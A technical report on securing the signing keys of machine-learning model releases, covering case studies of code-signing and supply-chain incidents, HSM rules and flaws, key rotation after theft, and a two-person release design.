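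| `PwDump7.exe` | Extracts password hashes from Windows | 26 July, 20:44:40 |

Attackers signed malware with Adobe's certificate without copying the signing key. Adobe said it stored its keys in HSMs in physically secure facilities and had confirmed that the attackers did not extract this one, according to a statement quoted in iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*. The attackers broke into another Adobe machine and moved from there to a build server. According to Brad Arkin of Adobe, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), they then requested signatures from the signing service "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software".

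CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities* reports that Adobe's build server could request signatures but had no other powers over the signing system. Adobe's restriction was sensible, but the attackers only needed to request signatures. The server also fell short of Adobe's own configuration standards, and Adobe had not noticed.

The HSM did make the attack easier to end. *Speaking of Code Signing* (Walton, 2012) reproduces Adobe's statement that it shut down the signing infrastructure as soon as it verified the malicious signatures. After that, the attackers could get no more signatures, whereas they could have kept signing with a copied key.

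Adobe had to revoke the certificate even though the key was in an HSM. On 4 October, ten weeks after the last known malicious signature, it revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July. This cutoff was just over two weeks before the earliest malicious signature, which gave Adobe some margin in case it had missed a file. Genuine programs signed after the cutoff also lost their valid signatures, so Adobe issued updates with a new certificate for every affected product. The revocation covered Adobe's Windows software and three applications that ran on both Windows and Macs.

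Adobe's timestamps put the first known signature two months before the announcement. Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?* inferred from the July date that attackers had been using the files for about three months, which the timestamps make unlikely.

With its key in an HSM, the small laboratory's release runner would be in the same position as Adobe's build server.

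### DigiCert, 2026: genuine certificates for the wrong people

An attacker can also get around a publisher's HSM by obtaining a new certificate in the publisher's name. In April 2026, attackers did this to customers of DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities.

On 2 April, somebody contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a ZIP file that appeared to contain a screenshot but held a Windows screensaver file, which can run code like any other program. According to DigiCert's incident report, as summarised in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026), security software blocked four attempts and the fifth succeeded. The malware infected two support analysts' computers. DigiCert found one infection the next day but missed the other until 14 April, because the security software on that computer was missing or not working.

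DigiCert's support staff can view a customer's account as the customer sees it. The account showed initialization codes for orders that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered, which customers use to collect their certificates. The attackers had access to approved orders and their codes. Together, these were enough to obtain the certificates, according to DigiCert's report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*.

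The attackers used some of these certificates to sign malware, so they must have controlled the matching private keys. The published accounts do not say where the keys were generated. The attackers did not have to extract anything from a customer's token or HSM, so even perfect key storage would not have protected the customer.

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates by 17 April, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* and SecurityWeek:

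| Reason for revocation | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Outsiders reported them in connection with malware | 11 |
| DigiCert's investigation linked them to the attacker | 16 |
| Precaution, because DigiCert could not confirm that the customer controlled them | 33 |
| **Total** | **60** |

NewMaxx writes that the attacker used all 27 linked certificates to sign malware, but the other accounts report this only for the 11 that outsiders found. In July, the security company Expel attributed the attack to part of GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese cybercrime group, according to The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026).

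DigiCert said in *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) that it "quickly revoked" the certificates. This is fair if measured from when it identified each certificate, because it revoked each one within 24 hours. But the last revocations came twelve days after outsiders began reporting misuse on 5 April. DigiCert had at first treated their reports as routine complaints.

DigiCert has since hidden initialization codes from support staff who view a customer's account, and now requires multi-factor authentication for administrative work. Hiding the codes is the more important change because the attackers used computers that were already logged in. NewMaxx notes that DigiCert's existing login system, which ties each login to a device, did not stop them.

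Model users can guard against this kind of fraud by accepting only the publisher's exact public key or certificate, rather than any valid certificate with the publisher's name. A certificate that the attackers obtained for a different key would then fail the check. But users have to update their settings whenever the publisher changes its key, as businesses that checked the fingerprint of OpenAI's certificate had to do.

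### The hardware-key rule and whether it covers models

Software publishers have had to keep certain keys in hardware since 1 June 2023. The rule comes from the CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and the makers of browsers and operating systems agree on standards. The Forum adopted the main change by ballot in spring 2022 (CA/Browser Forum, 2022), and a later ballot extended the deadline.

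The rule distinguishes ordinary certificates from extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the authority checks the company more thoroughly. These are the requirements in CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026):

| | Issued before 1 June 2023 | Issued since |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | A certified device, a computer's built-in security chip, or an uncertified USB device or SD card kept apart from the signing machine | A certified device, a cloud key service or a signing service |
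| EV certificate | A certified device | The same options as for an ordinary certificate |
| Proof for an ordinary certificate | The publisher's promise | The publisher's promise and a check by the certification authority |

An authority can make this check by shipping the customer a device with a key already inside or by asking for key attestation. It can also accept an audit by the publisher's own staff, which is much weaker evidence because it depends on people describing their systems correctly.

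The current version, dated June 2026, limits certificates issued since 1 March 2026 to 460 days, down from 39 months. Publishers have to renew more often, but a stolen key is useful for less time.

The rule refers to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, but also accepts a comparable international certification. FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in 2019, and NIST scheduled the last FIPS 140-2 certificates to lose their active status on 21 September 2026. The Forum lists both versions in its requirements for certification authorities' own keys, but still lists only FIPS 140-2 in those for publishers' keys. Since the wording is "at least FIPS 140-2", a FIPS 140-3 device presumably qualifies. An older HSM does not become insecure when its certificate expires, but a laboratory buying a new one should choose FIPS 140-3, especially if it sells to governments.

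The rule covers a model only if the publisher signs with a publicly trusted code-signing certificate. The Forum defines code as any "contiguous set of bits" that somebody has signed or could sign with the key for such a certificate, and a model's manifest fits this definition. Such a publisher would therefore have to keep the private key in hardware. The OpenSSF tool supports this by accepting a PKCS #11 address in place of the private key file when signing with a certificate.

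The Forum's rule does not cover most of the tool's other options. A raw key is outside it because it has no certificate, and the Forum exempts organisations that run a certification authority only for internal purposes. Sigstore issues certificates from its own root, which is separate from the authorities that Windows and macOS trust for ordinary programs. It holds its temporary keys in the runner's memory, which the rule would forbid if it applied. A laboratory can therefore keep its key in a plain file and publish a signed model without breaking the rule.

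Following the rule would not have protected Adobe, which already kept its key in an HSM. The Forum asks signing services to have controls against misuse, but it lets one server authenticate to another without a person taking part, so a compromised build server can still authenticate. The rule addresses the copying of keys, and publishers need other controls against other threats.

### Flaws in the devices themselves

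Researchers have occasionally extracted keys from certified devices. Two well-known flaws, both in products with chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, required very different kinds of access to exploit.

To exploit ROCA, a flaw that Czech researchers disclosed in 2017, an attacker needed only the public key. Infineon's software had generated RSA keys from prime numbers with a recognisable pattern, which made it much easier to work out the private key. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core. An attacker who divided the work among 1,000 cores could finish in about seven weeks.

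ROCA, a flaw in how some devices generated RSA keys, is an exception to the advice to generate keys inside the device, because keys generated elsewhere and imported were safe. Attestation would have made things worse by correctly confirming that a weak key came from the device. The flaw would not affect a key that the OpenSSF tool uses through PKCS #11, because the tool does not accept RSA keys from a device.

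EUCLEAK, an attack that the French company NinjaLab disclosed in 2024, affects elliptic-curve keys. The attacker has to take the device, open it and record its electromagnetic emissions while it signs. Small variations in the time of one calculation then reveal the private key. NinjaLab's equipment cost about €11,000. The flaw affected YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware older than version 5.7 and YubiHSM 2 modules with firmware older than 2.4.0. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so they have to replace the token.

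An attacker who has only infected a runner cannot use EUCLEAK. A laboratory that keeps its token in a safe probably does not need to replace an affected one urgently, but a company whose engineers travel with their tokens has more reason to act quickly. For most model publishers, misuse of the key through a compromised pipeline is a much more likely threat than either flaw.

### Controls on what the device signs

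**A separate signing service** has the only login to the HSM, so the pipeline has to send it signing requests. Adobe had such a service, but it signed whatever the build server sent. The laboratory's service could do better by refusing any model whose hashes engineers have not approved, but it would need to receive the whole manifest instead of only its digest. It should also run on a machine that the pipeline's administrators cannot change.

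A laboratory can rent a signing service instead of running one, but the provider knows little about what its customers intend to release. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that sold signatures to other criminals, including ransomware groups. The group set up hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Microsoft's cloud and created more than a thousand short-lived certificates through Microsoft's own signing service. Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the operation in May 2026. Secure key storage did not prevent the abuse, because the criminals were customers of the service. A hosted service can still keep a laboratory's key safe, but the laboratory has to set its own rules for what the service signs.

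**Approval of each release** puts a person between the request and the signature. Adobe's interim signing system added human checks after the attack. A person might well recognise a password-stealing tool among Adobe's files, but someone approving a model has to rely on its hashes instead, and should check them on a computer that the pipeline does not control. A touch on a registered hardware key is better approval than the tokens LiteLLM accepted, because the engineer has to be present.

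**Rate limits** on signing suit models better than ordinary software. A software company may sign thousands of files a day, but the OpenSSF tool makes one signature per model, however many files the model has. A lab that releases one model a month needs about 12 signatures a year, so it could limit its signing service to one signature a day and keep the key disabled between releases.

An attacker needs only one signature, so the limit may not prevent an attack. But if the attacker uses up the day's signature, the genuine release fails, which gives an engineer a reason to investigate. The limit does nothing if the attacker replaces the model within a genuine release, because the number of requests stays the same.

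**Threshold signing** divides a key among several holders so that a minimum number of them must take part in each signature. Suppose the key is 7, the starting value of a straight line that rises by 5 at each step. The next three values are 12, 17 and 22, and each of three holders receives one. Any two holders can work out where the line starts. The first two, for example, can calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. A single holder cannot, because lines with many different starting points pass through any one value.

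Real schemes use very large numbers, and the holders never put the secret back together. Each holder computes part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that users check with a single public key. To copy the key in this example, an attacker has to break into two holders' systems instead of one.

Threshold signing prevents misuse only if the holders check requests independently. If all three automatically sign whatever the pipeline sends, an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get a valid signature with one request. Threshold signing is also harder to build for ECDSA, which the OpenSSF tool uses with hardware keys, than for some other signature types. Sigstore's instructions for the tool do not include a threshold option, so the laboratory would need another product that behaves like a PKCS #11 device. For a small team, one HSM behind a service that requires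 two people's approval gives much of the same protection with less work.

**Audit logs** reveal misuse that other controls have missed. The Forum requires publishers who use a cloud key service to log every access, operation and configuration change. If the log shows 13 signatures but the laboratory released 12 models, the laboratory has to explain the extra signature.

Counting signatures does not reveal an attacker who replaces the model inside a genuine release, so the laboratory also has to compare the signed digests with its own list, as with Sigstore's log. Some cloud logs may record who requested a signature and when, but not the digest, so the signing service should record the digest separately. Nobody in the release team should be able to edit the log, because an attacker could then delete entries, as the LiteLLM attacker did.

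Somebody also has to read the log. Adobe started its investigation after it received the malicious files, two months after its service had signed them.

### Cost and availability

The hardware is affordable even for a small laboratory. A token costs tens of dollars and a small HSM several hundred. A key in a shared cloud key service normally costs a few dollars a month. A dedicated cloud HSM costs about $1.50 an hour, or nearly $1,100 a month, and adding a second for reliability doubles the bill. A publisher that signs 12 times a year would then pay about $2,200 per signature. A shared service is a better choice unless a customer or regulator requires dedicated hardware.

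Engineers' time is likely to cost more than the equipment. Somebody has to set up the permissions, keep the PIN safe, test the backup, and replace the key when staff leave or a device becomes obsolete. A signing service with its own approval system also needs maintenance, and a laboratory that cannot maintain one may be safer with a token and a written procedure.

Hardware adds new ways for a release to fail. Engineers can lose a token, and a cloud service can go down. Many tokens also lock after a few wrong PINs, so malware could block a release by entering wrong guesses. A second token with its own key, stored in another building, solves most of these problems if users already have both public keys.

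An outage of the signing device does not affect models that are already public, because users verify them with the public key. A laboratory that publishes once a month can wait several hours for two engineers to check the hashes, and can leave the device switched off for the rest of the month. Microsoft cannot work this way because it has to sign login tokens all day and cannot ask a person to approve each one.

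## Replacing a model-signing key after a suspected theft

A publisher who suspects that somebody has stolen its signing key has to regain control of its systems before it makes a new one, because an intruder who still has access can steal the replacement too. A sensible order is:

1. Isolate the affected machines.
2. Stop signing.
3. Establish the exposure window, the period in which a thief could have reached the key.
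4. Replace every credential that could reach the key.
5. Replace the key.
6. Tell everyone who verifies signatures.
7. Review the signatures made since the window opened.

Different people can do steps 1 and 2 at the same time, and both should take minutes.

### Why isolation comes before revocation

Revoking the stolen tokens first, as many engineers would, could have destroyed their files in May 2026. According to Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026), the malware from the TanStack attack installed a monitoring program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home directory. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the same behaviour, and both companies recommend removing the monitor before replacing any credentials.

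Neither company names a victim who lost files this way. *Mini Shai-Hulud*, by prosperinai, reports that a bug in the first version prevented the deletion on modern Linux, but that Wiz found an updated version. A publisher should assume the deletion works.

A worm that spread through the keyv and cacheable npm packages in August had a similar monitor. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that this monitor ran instructions the attacker supplied and could change remotely. Nobody could know in advance what revoking the token would do.

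Disconnecting the machine from the network solves the problem, because the monitor acts only when it receives an error from GitHub, and a disconnected machine receives no response. Disconnecting it also stops it from sending out stolen data. The disconnection should be complete, since a filtering proxy might return an error for a blocked request, which the monitor would treat as GitHub's.

Marinho advises leaving the machine switched on, because its memory is evidence, and copying the monitor's files before removing them. One of these files records when the monitor started, which helps establish the exposure window, but the monitor deletes itself after about 24 hours. Investigators also need to be careful with infected repositories, because both worms planted settings that ran the malware when somebody opened the folder in certain editors or coding agents. An engineer who opened the folder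 in one of these tools to inspect it could infect a clean laptop.

Marinho wants the machine cleaned before anyone revokes a token. Cleaning takes time, and the thief can keep using the token from another computer until it is revoked. By Marinho's explanation, the monitor is harmless on a disconnected machine, so a publisher could revoke the token immediately after isolating the machine and keep it offline until somebody has wiped it. The danger is that the same token may be on an infected laptop that nobody has found yet. If the thief is using the token to change releases, revoking it early is probably worth that risk. Otherwise, the publisher can spend an hour looking for other infected machines first.

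A GitHub-hosted runner disappears when its job ends, leaving nothing to isolate. The problem mostly affects engineers' computers and publishers' self-hosted runners.

### Stopping signatures and dating the exposure

The publisher can stop signing before the clean-up. It can disable the key in its hardware security module or cloud key service, which does not affect the GitHub token that the monitor is testing. With Sigstore, it can remove the release workflow's permission to request an identity token. With a raw key, deleting the copy in the pipeline stops the publisher's own releases, but anyone who stole a copy can still sign with it.

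The exposure window starts when an attacker could first have reached the key, which may be long before anyone noticed. The monitoring-software company Grafana Labs had to find that starting date for the GPG key that signed its packages. According to its *Grafana security update* (2023), an engineer found the private key and its passphrase in a build log on 24 August 2023. The company searched its other logs and found that the pipeline had also printed them on 1 August, which moved the start of the window back 23 days.

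Grafana revoked the key, issued a new one, re-signed its packages and told users roughly three hours after the discovery. It stated that "at no time did third parties have access". This is hard to reconcile with its decision to make the affected repositories internal "to prevent further leakage", which implies that outsiders might have been able to read the logs. Replacing the key was right whether or not outsiders had access.

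If a publisher's logs don't go back far enough to show when the exposure began, the only safe assumption is that it began when the key was created.

### The credential that Grafana missed

Grafana's second incident shows why step 4 has to be thorough. On 11 May 2026, malware from the TanStack attack ran on Grafana's runners and stole credentials. Grafana noticed that day and replaced the credentials it believed were affected, but missed a token belonging to a GitHub workflow that it had first judged unaffected (Grafana Labs, 2026).

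Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives the consequences:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malicious code runs and leaks credentials |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An attacker makes a first malicious commit through one of Grafana's automated accounts |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
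| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the breach |
| 16 May, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending all its GitHub applications |
| 17 May, 23:23 | Grafana confirms that it has replaced or suspended the last credential the attacker might have reached |

The missed credential gave the attacker access to all of Grafana's repositories. The first malicious commit came sixty hours after the theft. Grafana could have replaced every credential in that time, because the work took just under 30 hours once it decided to do so on 16 May.

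Grafana refused to pay the ransom. It found no access to customers' production systems and did not mention a stolen signing key in its review. The company also says the attacker did not alter its codebase, although its timeline lists malicious commits and their reversal on 17 May. The security firm Mandiant reached a narrower conclusion, finding no evidence of tampering in public organisations or in production repositories that Grafana delivers to users.

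Grafana began by asking which workflows the malware had reached, and one wrong answer undid the rest of the work. A publisher protecting a signing key can start from the key instead and list everything that could reach it. For the small laboratory, that list would include:

- the PIN, password or cloud role that permits signing
- the administrator accounts for the secret store or signing service
- every account, token and GitHub application that can change the release workflow or its cache
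- the build provider, if it stores the laboratory's secrets
- any backup of the key

The laboratory replaces all of these credentials, including the ones that show no sign of theft. If Grafana had made a new signing key on 12 May and stored it somewhere the attacker could access with the missed credential, the attacker could have taken the new key too.

Replacing a credential also has to include cancelling the old one, which LiteLLM failed to do with its leaked master key.

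After the breach, Grafana Labs stopped all non-critical code changes and resumed them repository by repository. Each repository first had to pass a full review and switch to short-lived, narrowly limited credentials from a central service. A publisher could require the same of each release workflow before giving it the new signing key.

### How verifiers reject the old key

A new key protects nobody who still accepts the old one. Whether verifiers can reject the old key depends on the signing method:

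| Method | How a verifier can reject the compromised signer | What the OpenSSF tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw key | Remove the old public key | The signature, against whichever public key the user supplies |
| Certificate | Check whether the issuer has revoked it | The certificate, against root certificates the user supplies |
| Sigstore | Require a different identity, or refuse particular log entries | The identity and provider the user supplies, and the log entry |

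For a key in a hardware device, the first row applies if users hold the bare public key, and the second applies if the key has a certificate.

A raw public key has no built-in way to be revoked, so every user has to remove the old copy, as with the key built into Terraform. According to Sigstore, the OpenSSF tool has been able since version 1.1.0 to check whether an identifier in the signature file matches the supplied key. This can show that a user is checking with the wrong key, but the identifier in a signature made with a stolen key still matches the old public key.

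A certificate's issuer can revoke it, and normally publishes a list of revoked certificates or answers queries about individual ones. Revocation works only if the verifier checks for it. Sigstore's instructions and its release notes up to version 1.1.1 describe no such check, and the command shown in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* takes root certificates but no revocation list. A publisher should therefore assume that the tool will accept a revoked certificate. The publisher can test this by signing a small file with a test certificate, revoking the certificate and verifying the file again. An operator who needs the check would have to run it separately before calling the tool. Removing the issuer's root certificate also blocks the revoked certificate, but the tool then rejects everyone else with a certificate from that issuer.

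A Sigstore certificate expires after ten minutes, so a thief cannot keep using it. Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* calls this "implicit revocation" and adds that the public log lets a publisher identify the one bad artifact without revoking everything else. Chainguard sells products based on Sigstore, but the argument is sound for future signatures. Somebody still has to tell verifiers to reject a false signature already in the log. Sigstore documents no option in the model-signing tool for refusing a particular log entry, so operators would need their own list of forbidden entries or model hashes and a program to check it.

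The laboratory could instead change its signing identity, for example by renaming `release.yml` to `release-2.yml` and telling users to require the new name. All signatures under the old identity would then fail, including genuine ones, so the laboratory would have to sign its genuine models again. A list of forbidden models is less disruptive if the laboratory knows exactly what the attacker signed, but a new identity is safer if it doesn't.

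The notice to users should identify the old and new keys, give the start of the exposure window, list any models known to be forged and tell operators which setting to change. A thief could publish a false notice that presents their own key as the replacement and sign it with the stolen key, so a signature from the old key doesn't prove that a notice is genuine. Users should compare the new key in at least two places, such as the publisher's website and a message to a known contact, chosen so that a thief with one stolen account could not change both.

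OpenAI could delay its revocations in 2026 because Apple was able to block newly signed fakes. Model publishers usually have no such second check, so, like GitHub, they should tell users to switch to the new key immediately.

### Trusted timestamps and the date of theft

Rejecting the old key also rejects the genuine models that the publisher signed with it. Trusted timestamps can keep some of these models valid by showing that they were signed before the theft. After signing a model, the publisher sends a digest of the signature to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. A thief who copies the key in May cannot get an April timestamp from the authority for a new signature. A date that comes only from the signer doesn't give this protection, because the thief could set their own computer's clock back to April.

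If the laboratory knows that its key could not have leaked before 10 May, verifiers can keep accepting signatures with a trusted timestamp before that date and reject the rest. Adobe used a similar cutoff in 2012.

A timestamp cutoff works only if the laboratory knows when the theft happened. If the cutoff is in May but the thief copied the key in March, a false model signed on 2 April would have a genuine timestamp and be accepted. The cutoff should be the earliest date on which the theft was possible. If the laboratory cannot establish that date, it cannot use timestamps to tell its own signatures from the thief's, and has to check each model against an independent record.

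Sigstore requires a trusted timestamp for ordinary verification, so keyless signatures already have one. After a theft, investigators can use these timestamps to identify the signatures made during the exposure window.

In a feature request still open in January 2026, a Sigstore contributor wrote that signatures made with the OpenSSF tool and an ordinary certificate had no trusted timestamps and became invalid when the certificate expired. The signature file already has a field for timestamps, so adding them would not require a new format. Until the tool supports them, a publisher who signs with certificates can have a timestamp authority stamp each signature file separately, but users would need another program to check the stamp.

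### Replacing keys through The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates that still works after someone steals a key. The main weakness of a raw public key is that users have no secure way to learn about its replacement, and TUF provides one.

Under TUF, users start with a root metadata file that lists the keys they should trust for each job. Holders of separate root keys sign this file. They keep these keys offline and use them only when the list changes. A threshold sets how many root keys must sign. If it is more than one, a thief with a single root key cannot change the list.

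The laboratory might give root keys to three people and require two signatures. Version 1 of its root metadata names release key A. If a thief steals A from the pipeline, the laboratory replaces it as follows:

1. An engineer generates release key B.
2. The laboratory writes version 2 of the root metadata, which names B and omits A.
3. Two of the three holders sign version 2 on offline computers.
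4. A user's program downloads version 2 and checks the signatures against the root keys in version 1.
5. The program also checks that version 2 has enough signatures from the root keys it lists itself, then stops trusting A.

The thief cannot reverse this, because A has no authority over the root metadata. The laboratory can replace a stolen root key in the same way, as long as two of the old root keys are still available and the thief does not have two. HashiCorp also separates long-term trust from daily signing, using one primary GPG key and several subkeys, but a thief would need only the primary key to take control of the system.

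An attacker who controls a user's network might try to hide version 2. TUF limits this by putting expiry dates on its metadata and by requiring a frequently renewed file, signed with another key, that identifies the latest release. If the user's program cannot get a current copy, it should refuse updates. The attacker could keep hiding version 2 for a while by stealing that other key as well, so the laboratory should not keep it beside the release key. Clusters without internet access need somebody to bring in new metadata regularly, or they will either stop accepting models or keep trusting a stolen key.

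Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own trust root, which includes Fulcio's root certificate, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. Users who verify keyless model signatures through the public service therefore benefit from TUF, but it doesn't protect a raw key that belongs to the laboratory. For that, the laboratory would have to run its own TUF repository, and users would need a program that fetches the current public key and passes it to the OpenSSF tool. This is a lot of work for a publisher that has only ten users and could telephone them instead. It makes more sense if thousands of clusters verify the publisher's models automatically.

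### Looking for signatures the publisher did not make

The publisher also needs to find out whether the thief signed anything. If the key was in a hardware security module or cloud key service, the publisher checks the audit log from the start of the exposure window. If the thief copied the raw key, the publisher can only search model hubs for signatures made with the old key and ask users to report any they find. This would probably miss a false model sent to one customer.

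With Sigstore, the publisher searches the public log for entries under its identity from the same period and compares them with its list of approved releases. The search should also cover other workflows and branches in its repositories, because some users may have set looser checks than the publisher recommends.

The publisher should keep monitoring the log after replacing the key, because a false entry months later would show that it had missed a credential, as Grafana did. If its GitHub account was just compromised, it should not run the monitor on GitHub Actions, where an attacker with an owner's token could turn the monitor off before signing. Monitoring the log cannot detect misuse of an old raw key, even if the publisher has since moved to Sigstore.

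### What re-signing costs

A publisher with 500 models of 200 gigabytes each has 100 terabytes to sign again. Hashing that much data at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 14 hours. Creating the 500 signatures takes very little time.

The speed is optimistic for one machine. In the Kubernetes tests described earlier, hashing a 140-gigabyte model after download took about 20 minutes, and 100 terabytes would take almost ten days at that rate. Storage can also limit the speed, because reading 2 gigabytes per second over a network requires a 16-gigabit-per-second connection. To finish sooner, the publisher can divide the models among several machines or use BLAKE3, a faster hash function added in version 1.1.0 of the tool. The publisher can also start with the most downloaded models and withdraw the ones nobody uses.

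Manual review may take longer than the automated work. If an engineer spends five minutes checking each model before approving it, 500 models will take nearly 42 hours.

Rehashing takes work, but the more serious risk is signing a false model that the thief may have put on the hub in place of the original. A publisher who hashes and signs whatever is there gives the false model a valid signature from the new key. Before signing, the publisher has to compare each hash with a record from before the exposure window.

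If the publisher has such a record, it can sign that earlier manifest with the new key instead of hashing the models again. This is safe if the publisher made the manifest from files it had tested, stored it before the earliest time the theft could have happened, and kept it where neither the pipeline nor a stolen account could change it. The manifest inside the public `model.sig` does not meet these conditions, because a thief with the signing key could have replaced that file.

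According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the library uses separate code to hash a model and to sign the resulting manifest. But its documented signing commands all start from the model's folder, so a publisher would probably have to write a small program to sign a stored manifest. The publisher should test that program before an emergency.

Signing the stored manifests does not show whether the files on the hub are still genuine. If someone has altered a file, users who check it against the new signature will see an error. The publisher can issue the new signatures first, then hash the hub's copies over the following days to find any altered files. Users who already have a model need only the new `model.sig` and public key, so they don't have to download 200 gigabytes again.

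## What the incidents share, and a release design that follows from them

Replacing a signing key takes a lot of work and depends on users who may not act, so a publisher should try to stop an attack before it reaches the key. The last column of the table below gives the earliest control that the affected organisation could have used itself. Several of these entries are judgements, because the public accounts leave gaps.

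| Incident | How access first arrived | Credentials exposed | Where the signing secret was | Extraction or misuse | Earliest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, 2012 | Break-in to another Adobe machine | The build server's right to request signatures | HSM | Misuse confirmed; Adobe ruled out extraction | Signing only approved files |
| HashiCorp, 2021 | Altered Codecov script | Environment variables | A variable in the same job | Extraction possible; no misuse found | Checking the script's hash |
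| HashiCorp, 2022–23 | Break-in at CircleCI | Secrets stored with CircleCI | With CircleCI or in a connected system | Extraction possible; no misuse found | Keeping signing keys away from the build provider |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Dependency confusion | Environment variables, SSH keys, personal files | None reported | None reported | One controlled package index |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Poisoned build cache | The release job's identity and an old upload token | No stored key | Misuse confirmed | No shared cache in release builds |
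| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Compromised security scanner | Upload credentials | No image-signing key yet | None reported | Pinning the scanner's version |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Compromised package | Signing certificate and notarization credentials | The signing workflow | Extraction unlikely, according to OpenAI; no misuse found | Minimum release age |
| DigiCert, April 2026 | Malicious file sent to support staff | Codes for collecting certificates | With the attackers, who used their own keys | Certificates obtained by fraud; no customer's key copied | Hiding the codes from support staff |
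| TanStack, May 2026 | An outsider's pull request | The release job's identity token | No stored key | Misuse confirmed | Not running outsiders' code with the project's privileges |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Compromised package on two employees' devices | Some credentials from repositories | Source code repositories | Extraction possible; no misuse found | Minimum release age on every device |
| GitHub, May 2026 | Malicious editor extension | Internal repositories | Not stated | Extraction possible; no misuse reported | Delaying extension updates |
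| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key in a public repository | Three GitHub tokens | A stored key that the pipeline could use | Misuse confirmed; extraction possible | Revoking the master key in May |

### How the attacks differed

Attackers got unauthorised signatures from the publisher's own systems in four of the twelve incidents, while nobody has publicly confirmed key extraction in any of them. Copying a key leaves few traces, so the lack of confirmed cases does not show that extraction is rare. In six of the incidents, the organisation replaced at least one signing key because somebody might have copied it.

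A thief can also sell or leak a copied key. Protos' *GitHub breach traced to poisoned VS Code extension* reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the malicious Trivy release, offered GitHub's internal repositories for sale at no less than $50,000 and said it would leak them for free if nobody bought them. If those repositories contained a signing key, the person who used it might have had no part in the original attack. So even if investigators find no misuse by the thief, a later buyer might still misuse the key.

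Only one of the twelve incidents, the PyTorch attack, started with dependency confusion. Five others started with genuine software that somebody had altered: a script, a scanner, an editor extension and two sets of JavaScript packages. Controlling the package index would have prevented only the PyTorch attack, but a laboratory should still do it because it is easy.

The incidents also differed in how many steps the attacker needed to get from running malicious code to reaching the signing key. In the HashiCorp incident in 2021 and the OpenAI incident in March 2026, the job that ran the malicious code already had access to the signing key or certificate. A publisher with this setup has to keep malicious code out of the job or move the key elsewhere, because there is no later step at which to catch the attacker.

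GitHub's case was at the other extreme, because the attackers went through TanStack and Nx first. The Hacker News describes this as a cycle in which attackers break into one trusted tool, steal credentials from its users and use them to break into the next. The attack took seven days, but most of the steps happened at other organisations, where GitHub could do nothing about them.

LiteLLM had far more opportunity to stop the October attack, because almost five months passed between the key leak and the release, and the attack went only through LiteLLM's own systems.

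Some attackers did not need a signing key because they could get a signature another way, or because their victims did not require signatures. A good release design therefore has to keep the key out of attackers' reach and check each request to use it.

### A release design for a 140-gigabyte model

Suppose the small laboratory now has five engineers and releases a 70-billion-parameter model about once a month. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, split into 28 files of 5 gigabytes each. Three more small files hold the model's settings and tokenizer.

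For each release, the laboratory writes an entry in a release plan. The names and digests here are invented:

```
model:            lab-70b, version 2.1
source:           small-lab/model, commit 4e9a07...
builder:          release.yml on the main branch
manifest digest:  91c7d2...   (added after testing)
planned date:     14 January
```

The plan is stored outside GitHub, and any change to it needs two people's approval. A release then goes as follows:

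1. **Build.** A new runner fetches the code at the planned commit and the trained weights, converts the weights and saves the 31 files in storage that does not allow overwriting. The job loads no shared cache and has no signing rights. The build platform signs the provenance with a key that the job cannot reach, as SLSA Level 3 requires.
2. **Test.** Engineers test the saved files on another machine. That machine also hashes them, and the engineers add the manifest digest to the plan.
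3. **Check.** A separate signing service compares the source and builder in the provenance with the plan. It then hashes the files and compares the manifest digest.
4. **Approve.** Two engineers, each on their own computer, compare the digest with the test record and touch a hardware authenticator, a small device that confirms its owner is present.
5. **Sign.** The service asks the HSM for one signature and saves `model.sig`.
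6. **Publish.** Another job uploads the files and the signature to the hub. It holds the upload token but cannot request a signature.
7. **Monitor.** A program in a separate account compares every signature in the HSM's log with the plan and alerts two people if it finds an extra one.

The manifest lists 31 digests, which is a lot to compare by eye. CoSAI suggests computing a root hash, a single digest that covers the whole list. The approvers then have only one value to check.

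The signing service should include this digest in the challenge that each authenticator signs, so that an approval for version 2.1 cannot authorise different files. Malware on one engineer's computer could still display the right digest while requesting approval for the wrong one. To get a signature this way, the attacker would have to deceive both engineers and get past the service's own check against the plan.

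Hashing the model in the signing service adds about 20 minutes at the speed measured in the Kubernetes tests described earlier, a short delay for a monthly release. The laboratory should pin the OpenSSF tool and its dependencies to known hashes, since this code runs alongside an open HSM session.

The design depends on having separate administrators for the GitHub organisation and the signing service. If one account can administer both, an attacker who steals it can switch off every check. The laboratory has five engineers, so one can run GitHub, another can run the signing service, and a third can be the backup for both, using a different account for each.

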